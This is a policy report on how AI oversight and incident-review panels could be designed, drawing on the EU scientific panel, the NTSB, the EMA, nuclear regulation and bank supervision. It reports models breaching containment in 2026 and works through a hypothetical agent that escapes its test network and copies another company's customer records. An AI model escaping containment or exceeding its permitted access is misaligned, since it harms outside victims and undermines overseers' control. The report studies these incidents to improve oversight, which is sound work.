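
The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or if a model appears to meet the legal conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

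If a few members believe that a new model could help criminals shut down power grids in several countries, they can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission. The draft must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The alert then needs the support of "at least a simple majority of the members", which means 31 of the 60, however many vote. If 40 members vote and 25 are in favour, the alert fails.

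A member who abstains or is on holiday therefore has the same effect as one who votes against. Recusals make the threshold harder to reach, because the regulation has no provision for excluding recused members from the count. If ten withdrew, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50. The rules of procedure could ease this with a *silence procedure*, in which members who raise no objection by a deadline count as agreeing. This would suit routine business, but a warning about a dangerous model would be more convincing if 31 people had explicitly endorsed it.

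Once the AI Office has the complete alert, it has two weeks to either take action, after informing the AI Board, or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives. The regulation does not require the Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, which is a strange omission because the Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information.

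Such a request needs support from fewer members but must meet more conditions. The rapporteur for a particular task must make it, with the authorisation of at least a third of all members, or 20 of the 60. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to weigh the request against the company's trade secrets. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the company a formal request.

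Only the rapporteur and contributors may read the documents the company sends in response to a request, and only for a limited time, after explaining how they will keep them confidential. An alert needs the votes of 31 members to pass. If it depended on those documents, at least 28 of those members would have to rely on three colleagues' account of them. Letting all members read the key passages on a secure system before they vote seems a modest risk, because they have already signed a confidentiality declaration. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may also have trouble getting documents, because only a rapporteur can request them and the Commission decides whether to appoint one.

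After an alert, the Commission may act but does not have to. It can use the AI Office's usual powers to demand documents and test models, appoint panel members to run an evaluation, and require the company to reduce the risk. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which requires the company to assess risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Companies that break the rules face fines or loss of access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

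The Commission can do much of this without an alert. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, covering model safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. An alert mainly forces the AI Office to decide quickly on something it might otherwise have postponed or missed.

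### The EU panel's first six months

The special meeting on 9 October, with Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, covered models that had escaped human control, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic followed this meeting. According to the European Commission, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

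ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told reporters the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. It therefore made sense to ask about *every* breach, though the answers can only be as complete as the companies' own monitoring.

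ECO's report dates these questions to Friday 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the Commission approached the companies in October and that formal investigations might begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

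The chair briefed the AI Board on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The panel first met in person five days later, when it was still deciding the scope of its initial work.

The Commission had not publicly mentioned any qualified alert from the panel as of 25 November. The panel could still have sent one, since the Commission may withhold opinions that contain trade secrets. An alert about the summer's incidents would also have added little once the AI Office was questioning the companies, so a better test will be a case where the panel spots a dangerous model before the office does.

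### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had a more impressive record than the EU panel has so far, but it lasted only three years. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 members. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, and others came from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. They kept their main jobs while serving. This mix gave the board contacts in government and current knowledge of how attackers operate. The board had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate.

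The board completed three reviews. The first, in 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, software used inside thousands of other products. The second, in 2023, covered the hacking group Lapsus$. In the third, in 2024, the board found that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, and called the company's security culture inadequate. After repeated questions from the board, Microsoft also corrected its public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained a crucial digital key. The board did this without a subpoena, though Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate because the US government is one of its largest customers.

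Critics, including witnesses at the January 2024 Senate hearing, worried that members who worked for security companies might have to judge a competitor or a customer. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, took no part in the Microsoft review. She worked at Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. Government members could have conflicts too. The order that created the board required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies. The board never did that review, which would have meant examining the government's own defences.

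In late 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of everyone on its advisory committees, including the board. The review stopped without published findings. The board's earlier reports survive, but the group that had learned how to produce them broke up. Because Congress had never established the board in law, the department could remove its members without showing that they had done anything wrong.

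### Protecting members from removal

A fixed term gives little protection if somebody can end it early. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should get which vaccines, and its members had staggered fixed terms. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of them. He named eight replacements two days later. One withdrew, and the other seven met before the end of the month and voted to recommend flu vaccines only if they contained no thimerosal. Some campaigners had long blamed this preservative for autism, although large studies had found no link.

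US law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of views, and medical organisations used this rule to challenge the new membership in court. The rule limits whom a minister can appoint but gives the old members no right to keep their seats. The dismissals also made the federal advice less influential, because several western states formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice.

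Stronger protection usually combines a fixed term with *dismissal only for cause*, meaning members can lose their posts only for reasons listed in law. Requiring more than one authority to agree to a dismissal also helps. In the UK, for example, the finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to remove the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts.

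| Body | Who appoints members | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | The Commission | The Commission, for losing independence or breaching confidentiality |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Mainly the Department of Homeland Security | The department, without giving a reason |
| US vaccine advisory committee | The health secretary | The health secretary, without giving a reason |
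| NTSB | The president, with Senate approval | By statute, the president, for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility (chair) | The finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | The finance minister, with the same committee's consent |

The EU panel has moderate protection. The Commission's call for applicants added a vaguer ground for dismissal, that a member can no longer contribute effectively. The regulation does not include this ground, so a member dismissed on it would have a plausible case in the EU courts. It would be much easier to wait up to two years and not renew a troublesome expert's appointment, because that requires no explanation.

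In the United States, laws that allow members to be dismissed only for cause have become unreliable protection. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for reasons listed in the statute. In 2020 the Court read that decision narrowly, as covering expert bodies with several members that do not exercise substantial executive power. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several agencies with this kind of protection without relying on the statutory reasons. In three interim orders between May and September, the Court let him keep them out of office while their lawsuits continued. It heard argument that December on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

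Trump also removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. An investigation board has a better legal argument for protecting its members from removal than the FTC does, since it makes no rules and punishes nobody. But Markey's proposed AI board could not safely rely on a removal protection that did not keep Brown in his job. Even a successful lawsuit may come too late to get an unfinished inquiry published. Humphrey had already died when his case reached the Court, and the dispute was over his unpaid salary.

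One alternative is to place the board under Congress. The Supreme Court accepted in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people chosen by Congress may investigate and report but may not enforce the law. Neither of the proposed US boards would enforce the law anyway. Congressional leaders of both parties already appoint the 12 members of a commission on economic and security relations with China. The president could not dismiss the members of an AI incident board set up this way, but its investigators might find it harder to get classified material from the executive branch.

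Members also need money for staff, travel and computing, and a government that cannot dismiss them can still withhold it. The NTSB must send its budget request to Congress at the same time as it sends it to the White House, so legislators can see what the president's officials cut. The EU panel has no budget of its own. The Commission's departments pay its expenses from available funds, and they would have to agree to fund any investigation that needed a lot of computing power.

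### Who protected experts answer to

The objection to these protections is that voters cannot remove the experts or, if the protections work, elect anyone who can. Kennedy's department made a version of this argument when it dismissed the vaccine committee, saying that the new administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of members until 2028. A newly elected government can reasonably ask why its predecessor's appointees should shape policy for most of its term.

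The strength of this argument depends on what the experts can do. The vaccine committee's votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families might not afford them, so its members had some power over public spending. Investigators who can only publish findings leave the decision with elected politicians, who can reject the advice and explain why. Protecting these investigators takes very little power from voters and gives voters information a government might prefer to hide. The case for protection is much weaker if a panel can block the release of an AI model, because someone accountable to the public should be able to overrule the panel.

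Even investigators exercise judgement when they choose cases and decide whose mistakes to emphasise. They may also be lazy, or their knowledge may be out of date in a field that changes within months. Dismissal for cause should therefore cover members who do not do the work, and a legislature should be able to question the panel about its choices. A newly elected government could still choose new members when terms end, provided that members who have started a review may finish and publish it. That rule would have let the Cyber Safety Review Board complete its report on Salt Typhoon.

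## Specialist divisions and how their findings are combined

A review panel has to combine its members' separate knowledge into one conclusion. A serious AI incident may involve the design of a test, the training of a model, the security of a network and a manager's decision to go ahead, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of these. Large review bodies therefore often work in *specialist divisions*, each of which handles one discipline or type of risk. Air crash investigators, medicines assessors and nuclear inspectors all work this way, but they combine their specialists' findings differently.

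### The path of a case

A case starts with intake, when an officer reads the first report, decides whether it falls within the body's remit and asks the company to keep the evidence. First reports are often wrong, so it is safer to record what happened and leave the type of cause open. For example, an officer who relied on the early account of the Hugging Face attack and filed it as cheating on a test might have sent it only to experts on test design.

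The body then assigns the case to divisions. The usual mistake is to choose them by the event's most visible feature, so that a break-in goes to the security experts and nobody asks how the model was trained. A division cannot offer to contribute to a case it has not heard about. Sending every division a one-page summary, with a day or two to ask to join, would prevent most of these omissions with little extra work.

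A lead reviewer, or rapporteur, plans the work and drafts the conclusion. Leads tend to see a case through their own discipline. They may also lack the authority to make a division do more work, in which case they can only compile the reports as submitted.

Each division examines its part and writes findings that rely on facts from other divisions' fields. For example, a security specialist may judge a network adequate because the model was known to be poor at attacking networks, without checking how old that knowledge was. If the specialist does not write the assumption down, nobody else can check it either.

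The lead then reconciles the findings by comparing them and dealing with contradictions and gaps. Contradictions are easier to find than gaps, because both conflicting statements appear in the reports, while nothing in the reports shows what is missing. The lead may be tempted to settle a contradiction with wording vague enough for both divisions to accept, which hides the disagreement from whoever decides.

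Finally, the whole body adopts the conclusion, changes it or sends it back. Most members have read only a summary, so they may defer to the lead. They may also rewrite a technical finding during the meeting without asking the specialists whether the new wording is still correct.

### Air crashes and the party system

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 other transport accidents a year. It manages this partly by borrowing experts from outside organizations, called *parties*. The FAA is automatically a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB chooses the others, which generally include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Parties may send only people with useful technical knowledge, and they may not send lawyers.

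For a major crash, the NTSB sends a "Go Team". Each of its investigators heads a working group in one specialism, whose members come from the parties to the investigation. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), a guide for its staff, lists 13 specialisms, including weather, engines, human performance, maintenance records and metallurgy. A single investigation could involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties. During the investigation, specialists answer to the head of their group before their employer.

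Each group keeps one official set of notes. Every member must sign the notes when work at the crash site ends, and anyone who disagrees with part of them also attaches written reasons. All the groups meet in the evenings, and each head spends five to ten minutes reporting the day's facts and the next day's plans, but nobody may discuss the cause of the crash. Guidance from the NTSB (2024) still provides for these meetings. The ban on theories stops the team from settling on an explanation too early, and stops a manufacturer from promoting one. Its drawback is that a half-formed theory often prompts an engineer to ask the weather specialist the right question. NTSB staff can raise such matters at a separate meeting without the parties.

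The investigator-in-charge has to make sure that each relevant issue is covered by a group. Under the 2002 manual, the investigator-in-charge must also look for discrepancies and loopholes in the groups' findings and either resolve them or take them to senior managers. If several groups are moving towards the same question, such as how an airline trained its mechanics, the investigator-in-charge brings them together and divides the work. Two groups are not allowed to report on the same area. This saves effort, but it also makes one group less likely to catch another's mistakes.

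The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They can submit their own view of the cause, which goes on the public file. NTSB staff then draft the final report and circulate it to the heads of the groups. Staff aim for consensus but don't have to reach it, and the memo that accompanies the draft to the Board must set out any remaining disagreements. The Board, which has five members when every seat is filled, votes in public. Members can demand more investigation and can publish a dissent. The memo shows them where the specialists differed, which is probably the most useful feature of the system for an AI body to copy.

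Another good habit is to write a conclusion even about issues that turned out not to matter (for example, that wind played no part). Readers can then distinguish what investigators ruled out from what they never considered.

The inquiry into USAir Flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, shows why the specialist groups need one another. Boeing favoured the view that a startled pilot had pushed the wrong rudder pedal and held it down, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. The flight recorder did not capture the rudder's position, so the systems specialists could not settle this alone. They tested the valve that controlled the rudder, and other specialists simulated the flight path. Specialists also studied the first officer's grunts and breathing on the voice recording, which suggested that he was straining against a pedal. In 1999 the Board concluded that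 a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilots commanded.

That same year Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, was waiting for a study of the party system from RAND, an outside research organisation. Critics objected that the companies with the most to lose financially were helping to determine the cause of the crash, as Salon (1999) put it. In the study, *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) found that the party system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. They were at least as worried about the NTSB's own weaknesses, including too little training and equipment and poor control of information. They also found that causes had become harder to trace as electronics played a larger part in flight (Los Angeles Times, 1999).

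Their verdict is favourable, but it is old and the NTSB commissioned it. Some experts have continued to disagree with the NTSB's reliance on companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) describes an argument that the agency should get more of its expertise from government laboratories and universities.

This argument is much stronger for AI. In aviation the parties usually have opposing interests, so an airline that blames the engine will face a manufacturer with its own experts and access to the same facts. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, one developer may have trained the model, written the test, run the network and supervised the staff. No other party knows as much, except perhaps the victim about its own systems. An AI investigation board cannot understand the system without the developer's engineers,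 so it should admit them to its working groups. But it also needs independent specialists in every group where no other party knows enough to challenge the developer.

Lebow and colleagues also wanted the NTSB to give a fuller statement of causes. This matters for any body with specialist divisions because, if the report has to name one probable cause, the divisions will compete over whether it falls in their own area. A list of contributing causes can include a weakness in the test, a tendency in the model and a management decision.

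### Two assessors for one medicine

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new medicines for the EU, deliberately does some of this work twice. Its committee on human medicines has a member from each EU country and from Iceland and Norway, and can add up to five more to supply expertise it lacks. For each application, the committee appoints two members as *rapporteur* and *co-rapporteur*. Each has a team of assessors, usually from a national medicines agency, who together cover how the company makes the drug, the results of laboratory and animal studies, and the results of trials on patients.

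In the classic version of the procedure, the two teams assess the same application separately and exchange reports only when both have finished. If one team has misread a trial, comparing the reports is likely to reveal the mistake. Another committee member reviews the reasoning in both reports, and a rapporteur from the agency's safety committee examines how the company plans to monitor risks once the drug is on sale. The committee combines all their objections into one list of questions for the company. The assessment may take up to 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to prepare its answers.

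If the committee needs deeper knowledge, it can put written questions to a scientific advisory group of outside specialists in a field such as cancer, neurology or vaccines. Patients sometimes take part. The group's advice does not bind the committee, which remains responsible for weighing the whole case. The weakness of this arrangement is that narrowly worded questions can exclude relevant advice. Neurologists who are asked only whether a drug slows a disease may never get to say that hospitals could not monitor its side effects. An advisory group should therefore be free to add its own questions.

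Lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, shows what the committee adds to its specialists' findings. In July 2024 the committee recommended against approval because it thought the modest slowing of the disease did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, for which the EMA appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur so that nobody judges an appeal against their own assessment. In November the committee recommended the drug only for patients with no more than one copy of a gene variant that raises this risk. Separate specialists in benefits and harms could each have been right about the average patient and still have missed this answer, because it depended on how harm varied between patients.

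An AI panel could use two leads from different disciplines when it signs off on the most dangerous models. For example, an expert on test design and an expert on biological weapons could read the same results separately and then compare their conclusions. Doing this for every case would tie up scarce experts. Using two leads also protects only against errors they do not share, so their agreement means little if both rely on the same faulty logs.

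### A reactor, topic by topic

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assess a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it. It splits the design into around 20 technical topics, such as structural integrity, control systems, chemistry, human factors, and hazards like fire and flooding. The designer submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the reactor is safe. Specialist inspectors in each topic test their part of the case against the same set of safety principles. They begin with the main claims and later examine the detailed evidence.

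An inspector who finds a gap can ask a question, record a formal observation or, for a serious shortfall, raise a regulatory issue that the designer must resolve. The topic reports then inform a single decision on whether the design is acceptable. Because every topic uses the same principles and the same grades of concern, managers can compare a problem in the chemistry with one in the electrical supply. AI reviewers have no system as uniform as this, so one division might use "high risk" to mean likely and another to mean catastrophic.

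The assessment of the EPR, a French reactor design, shows the topic system working. In 2009 control specialists objected that the reactor's normal control system and its emergency protection system were too closely connected. Both also relied on computers, so one fault might disable them together. British, French and Finnish regulators raised the same concern in a joint statement. The designers added a simpler backup that did not use computers.

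The British regulators also treated some matters as cross-cutting and covered them in a separate report. They later added the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident to these matters. A flood that cuts the power affects the electrical supply, the cooling and the storage of used fuel all at once, and an inspector responsible for any one of these could reasonably have expected a colleague to deal with it. An AI panel could immediately, and with little effort, assign such questions to a named owner.

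An AI panel could borrow the topics, common principles and cross-cutting report from the EPR assessment, but the assessment's pace would be harder to adopt. It ran from 2007 to the end of 2012. AI developers replace their models within months, so an AI panel would have to do the same work in weeks.

### The hazard between specialisms on the 737 MAX

Specialists can each do a tolerable job and still miss a hazard that lies between their specialties. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. The FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, chaired the team, and the 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities.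 The team reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing first specified MCAS for turns at high speed, then extended the software to low speeds during flight tests. It decided that high speed was still the critical case, so it did not update the system's safety assessment, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the later versions. A separate analysis of the whole aircraft covered faults in the sensors MCAS used, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In that analysis, Boeing had examined only the worst combination of faults. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to look again when it added MCAS, and it did not examine what a single faulty sensor could now do.

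The safety case also depended on pilots. Boeing assumed that a crew would correct the aircraft's trim each time MCAS moved it, so that several false activations would be no worse than one. But a bad sensor could set off other warnings at the same time, and nobody had fully assessed the combined workload for the crew. The FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs also lacked a full picture of MCAS, because of a decision to remove it from the draft operating manual.

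Nobody evaluated MCAS as a whole. Its description was spread across several documents, many of them revisions of papers about the previous 737 model. An FAA engineer could have read any one of them carefully and found little to worry about.

Specialisation does not explain all of this. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The team found signs of undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Members of the team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but extra engineers reading the same scattered documents might also have missed the problem.

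Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to connect the specialisms by judging how design changes would affect the whole aircraft. The review team did not object to this in principle, as long as the engineers had good information, but the descriptions were so fragmented that the engineers might not have had it. On an AI panel, even a capable lead reviewer needs a single, current description of the system, including every change since the last review.

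Boeing produced something similar after the crashes. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing wrote a document explaining how its hazard analyses for the aircraft and for each system fitted together, and how it used an analysis of single and multiple failures to check them. Boeing also submitted an integrated safety assessment in August 2020, and the advisory board accepted both.

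The international team also lacked expertise in maintenance, which the FAA had asked it to consider, so it said it could not reach a judgement and recommended a study. This was the right response, and a body can more easily recognise such a gap when it has a list of the disciplines it is supposed to cover.

### Six divisions for AI

A standing panel for AI could reasonably start with these divisions:

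- **Evaluation method:** whether a test measured what its designers intended, with suitable tools, enough attempts and a fair way of scoring.
- **Model behaviour and training:** why a model acted as it did, and what in its training or instructions encouraged it.
- **Cyber misuse:** what an attacker could do with the model, and how much harm would follow.
- **Biological and chemical misuse:** whether the model would help somebody to make or use a weapon.
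- **Information security:** whether the developer can keep its models, data and test systems under control.
- **Organisational decisions:** who approved what, on what information and under what pressure.

Most of these divisions correspond to fields in which the EU panel recruits. The main addition is a division for organisational decisions, which developers may like least. The case for it is that companies deliberately lowered safeguards before the 2026 break-ins, and that the Hugging Face inquiry could not examine OpenAI's own decisions. This division needs people who have run safety-critical operations or investigated accidents in them. A machine-learning researcher would need some retraining to do the work.

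Evaluation method and model behaviour need separate divisions because they offer rival explanations of the same result. If a model fails a dangerous task, one division will ask whether the test was too weak and the other whether the model lacked the ability or held back. A single division would be tempted to settle on the explanation it knows best. Cyber misuse and information security require similar skills, so a small panel could assign both to the same people. It should still list the questions for each separately, since a model that is useless to criminals can do damage on a badly protected network. Biology and chemistry need their own division mainly because the experts are rare and some of the evidence is secret.

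The EU panel also recruits experts in measuring computing power, but their knowledge rarely helps explain an incident, so a panel can call them in as advisers when needed. It can do the same with psychologists when a model has harmed its users, and with specialists in finance or medicine.

Six divisions could create the kind of gaps that hid the danger in MCAS. For a minor incident, two or three people with mixed backgrounds would do better with no divisions at all. For a serious one, a group of generalists would still have gaps, and would have no list of who was meant to cover what. Each division should have two members, so that one recusal does not leave it empty. That makes twelve people, which a national body can afford, particularly if some of them serve in more than one division. The panel should review the list of divisions every year, because a scheme drawn up in 2023 might well have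 had no place for agents that attack other companies during tests.

### An agent under test reaches another company

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a long software task. The agent is supposed to stay on the test network, but it gets into an outside company's systems and copies some customer records. The developer notices four days later and stops the test. All six divisions receive the summary, and each has questions.

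| Division | What it would ask |
|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Did the task or its scoring reward the agent for going outside? Were the limits clear in its instructions? |
| Model behaviour and training | Did the agent recognise that it was leaving the test? Has it done anything similar before? |
| Cyber misuse | How much skill did the intrusion take, and could a criminal get the same help from the model? |
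| Biological and chemical misuse | Did the agent reach any dangerous biological or chemical information? If not, the division withdraws. |
| Information security | Why could the agent leave the test network, and why did nobody notice for four days? |
| Organisational decisions | Who approved the test, what did they know, and did anyone object? |

Suppose that in March the security team approved the test network for an older model that was poor at breaking into computers. In May the evaluation team switched to a much stronger model and turned off a safeguard to find out what the model could do without it. Both teams had the authority to make these decisions.

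The evaluation division assumes the network was sealed and finds the test reasonable. The information security division finds that the network met the company's standard for the model it was approved for. The organisational division finds that each decision was properly signed. All three reports clear the developer, but no division has checked whether anyone reconsidered the network when the model changed. Boeing's safety assessment had the same weakness, since it did not cover later changes to the software.

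The lead reviewer can catch this by requiring every division to end its report with a list of facts that it relied on but did not check, including the version and date of anything it took from another team. Here, the evaluation division writes that it assumed a sealed network, and the security division writes that it assumed the March model. The lead compares the two lists and sees that the approval and the test concerned different models. The lead then gives both divisions a joint question, with a named person responsible and a deadline, and asks the organisational division whose job it was to notice the change.

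Other questions have no natural owner either:

- Are other tests still running on the same network?
- Has the outside company received everything it needs to protect its customers?
- Can the developer still use the results of this test to support a release?
- Would the agent have left the network if only one of the changes had been made?

The lead has to ask about other tests on the first day, without waiting for the divisions' reports, because another agent may be about to do the same thing. The question about the victim also has to come early, because customers whose records have been copied may need to act within days. The question about the combined changes can wait for an experiment, as long as the developer has kept a working copy of the model.

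For this to work, the lead needs the power to require joint work and to delay the final report until an answer arrives, but should not be able to rewrite a division's technical findings. If the security division does not accept that the change of model mattered, its objection should go to the whole panel in its own words. A colleague from another discipline should also read the lists of assumptions, since a lead who trained as a security engineer might also assume that the network is sealed. The published report should include any questions still open at the deadline and explain why nobody could answer them.

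## Term limits and rotating membership

A panel has to decide how long to keep its specialists. New members need time to learn how the panel works and how each developer builds and tests its models, but members who stay for years may grow too close to company staff or judge new models by what they knew about old ones. The usual remedy is rotation, but the word can mean four different arrangements, and findings about one may not apply to another.

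### Four arrangements called rotation

A panel can replace its members when their terms end. Newcomers bring recent knowledge and have no earlier opinions to defend, but departing members take their experience with them.

An expert body can also keep its members and move them between divisions. This gives members a broader view and might help them notice hazards that fall between specialisms. It works best between related subjects, such as cyber misuse and information security. An expert on biological weapons who moved to the division on model training would be a beginner there.

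A body can keep the same members and specialisms but rotate which company each reviewer covers. A reviewer who has handled OpenAI's cases for two years might take over Anthropic's. This deals directly with friendships between reviewers and a company's staff, but the reviewer's knowledge of OpenAI's systems is no longer much use. Because there are so few developers, the same reviewer could be back at OpenAI within several years. A developer may also object if someone who has seen its unreleased models starts reviewing a rival.

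Finally, a panel can draw a small team at random for each case. This prevents a company from cultivating its reviewers in advance and whoever runs the panel from picking friendly ones. A purely random draw might send three security experts to a biology case, so it is better to draw one member from each relevant division. With six divisions of two members each, a case that needs all six has 64 possible teams, but a company guessing its biology reviewer would still be right half the time. If one of the two biology members were recused, the other would have to serve.

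### Staggered terms

If *n* members serve staggered terms of *T* years, *n*/*T* of them leave each year, and at a typical moment the members have served an average of *T*/2 years. On a twelve-member body with four-year terms, three members would leave each year and average service would be two years. Just after each annual change, three members would be new, and three each would have served one, two and three years.

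If all the four-year terms on a twelve-member panel end together, members' average service rises from zero on the first day to four years on the last, averaging two years over the whole term. An incident in the first month would go to twelve people who had never handled a case together. An appointing minister could also replace the whole panel in one day. Staggered terms would slow this down, but a government that lasted four years could still replace all twelve members, one group at a time. Terms would have to be eight years long for half the members to outlast such a government.

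The EU panel's two-year terms end together. Resignations do not stagger them, because under the European Commission's rules a replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term.

To start a staggered panel, the appointing authority has to give the first members unequal terms, with three members serving one year, three serving two, three serving three and three serving four. Members with one-year terms would barely have time to learn the job, so they should be eligible for a full term afterwards. If the two members of each division finish their terms two years apart, a newcomer will always join a colleague with two years' experience.

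### How long a term should be

A simple model shows the trade-off between learning and growing familiarity. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real panel. After *t* years, a member's value to the panel is:

(1 − e^(−t/a)) − bt

The part in brackets is what the member has learned. It starts at 0 and approaches 1, which stands for full competence. The learning time, *a*, is how long it takes to get 63% of the way there, and after three times as long the member has got 95% of the way. The yearly cost of growing familiarity, *b*, is the share of full value that the member loses each year by becoming too close to the companies. The average value over a term of *T* years is:

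1 − (a/T)(1 − e^(−T/a)) − bT/2

If the learning time is one year and familiarity subtracts 0.1 a year, the average over a term is about 0.47 for two years, 0.55 for four and 0.48 for eight. The four-year average is the highest of the three because members serving two years spend too much of the term learning, while those serving eight stay long after their judgement has started to suffer.

The best term in this case is about 4.3 years. A member's value peaks after 2.3 years, but a replacement would start from zero, so the panel does better to keep each member until their value has fallen to its average over the whole term.

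| Learning time (*a*) | Yearly cost of familiarity (*b*) | Best term | Average value over that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 | 4.3 years | 0.56 |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 5.5 years | 0.38 |
| 6 months | 0.1 | 3.1 years | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 2.8 years | 0.38 |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 6.3 years | 0.68 |
| 6 months | 0.2 | 2.2 years | 0.56 |

The best term is longer when members learn more slowly and shorter when familiarity does more harm, but neither effect is very strong. When the term is several times the learning time, its best length is roughly the square root of 2*a*/*b*, so doubling the learning time lengthens the term by less than half. The average is also not very sensitive to the exact length. With the values in the first row, any term between three and six years gives an average within about 0.02 of the best.

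The model leaves out the work of finding and checking a new member. If each replacement took the equivalent of half a year's work by a fully competent member, the best term in the first row would rise from 4.3 to 5.4 years. The model also treats members as if they worked alone, although newcomers learn faster beside an experienced colleague. It assumes that familiarity does damage gradually, although a single job offer could do the same damage in a week. It also leaves out the possibility that members work more carefully when they know a successor will read their files.

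### Banks with two supervisors

US banking is an unusually good test of reviewers who take turns. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have alternated in examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Alternating was mainly meant to spare banks two examinations in the same year.

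Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied bank examinations from 1996 to 2010 in which federal and state supervisors took turns. Each examination ended with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The supervisors alternated on a timetable that didn't depend on the bank's condition, so any consistent difference in ratings had to come from the supervisors. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably leaves the most room for discretion.

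Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal supervision. Some of their figures began to change in the six months before a federal examination, which suggests that they were preparing for the tougher examiner.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state leniency was associated with later trouble, which suggests that federal supervisors were not simply too harsh. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to become severely distressed. They also compared banks before and after the supervisors began alternating, using similar banks whose supervision had not changed as a control group. Before alternation, both supervisors examined the bank each time, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the stricter one prevailed. Ratings became more lenient once the supervisors took turns.

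State regulators disputed some of the data but were more concerned that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* The concern is fair, but the fixed timetable left the researchers little room to favour one side, and the FDIC, which did not employ them, was also tougher than the states. The claim about harm is weaker, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random. In the 2014 journal version, Agarwal and colleagues say only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

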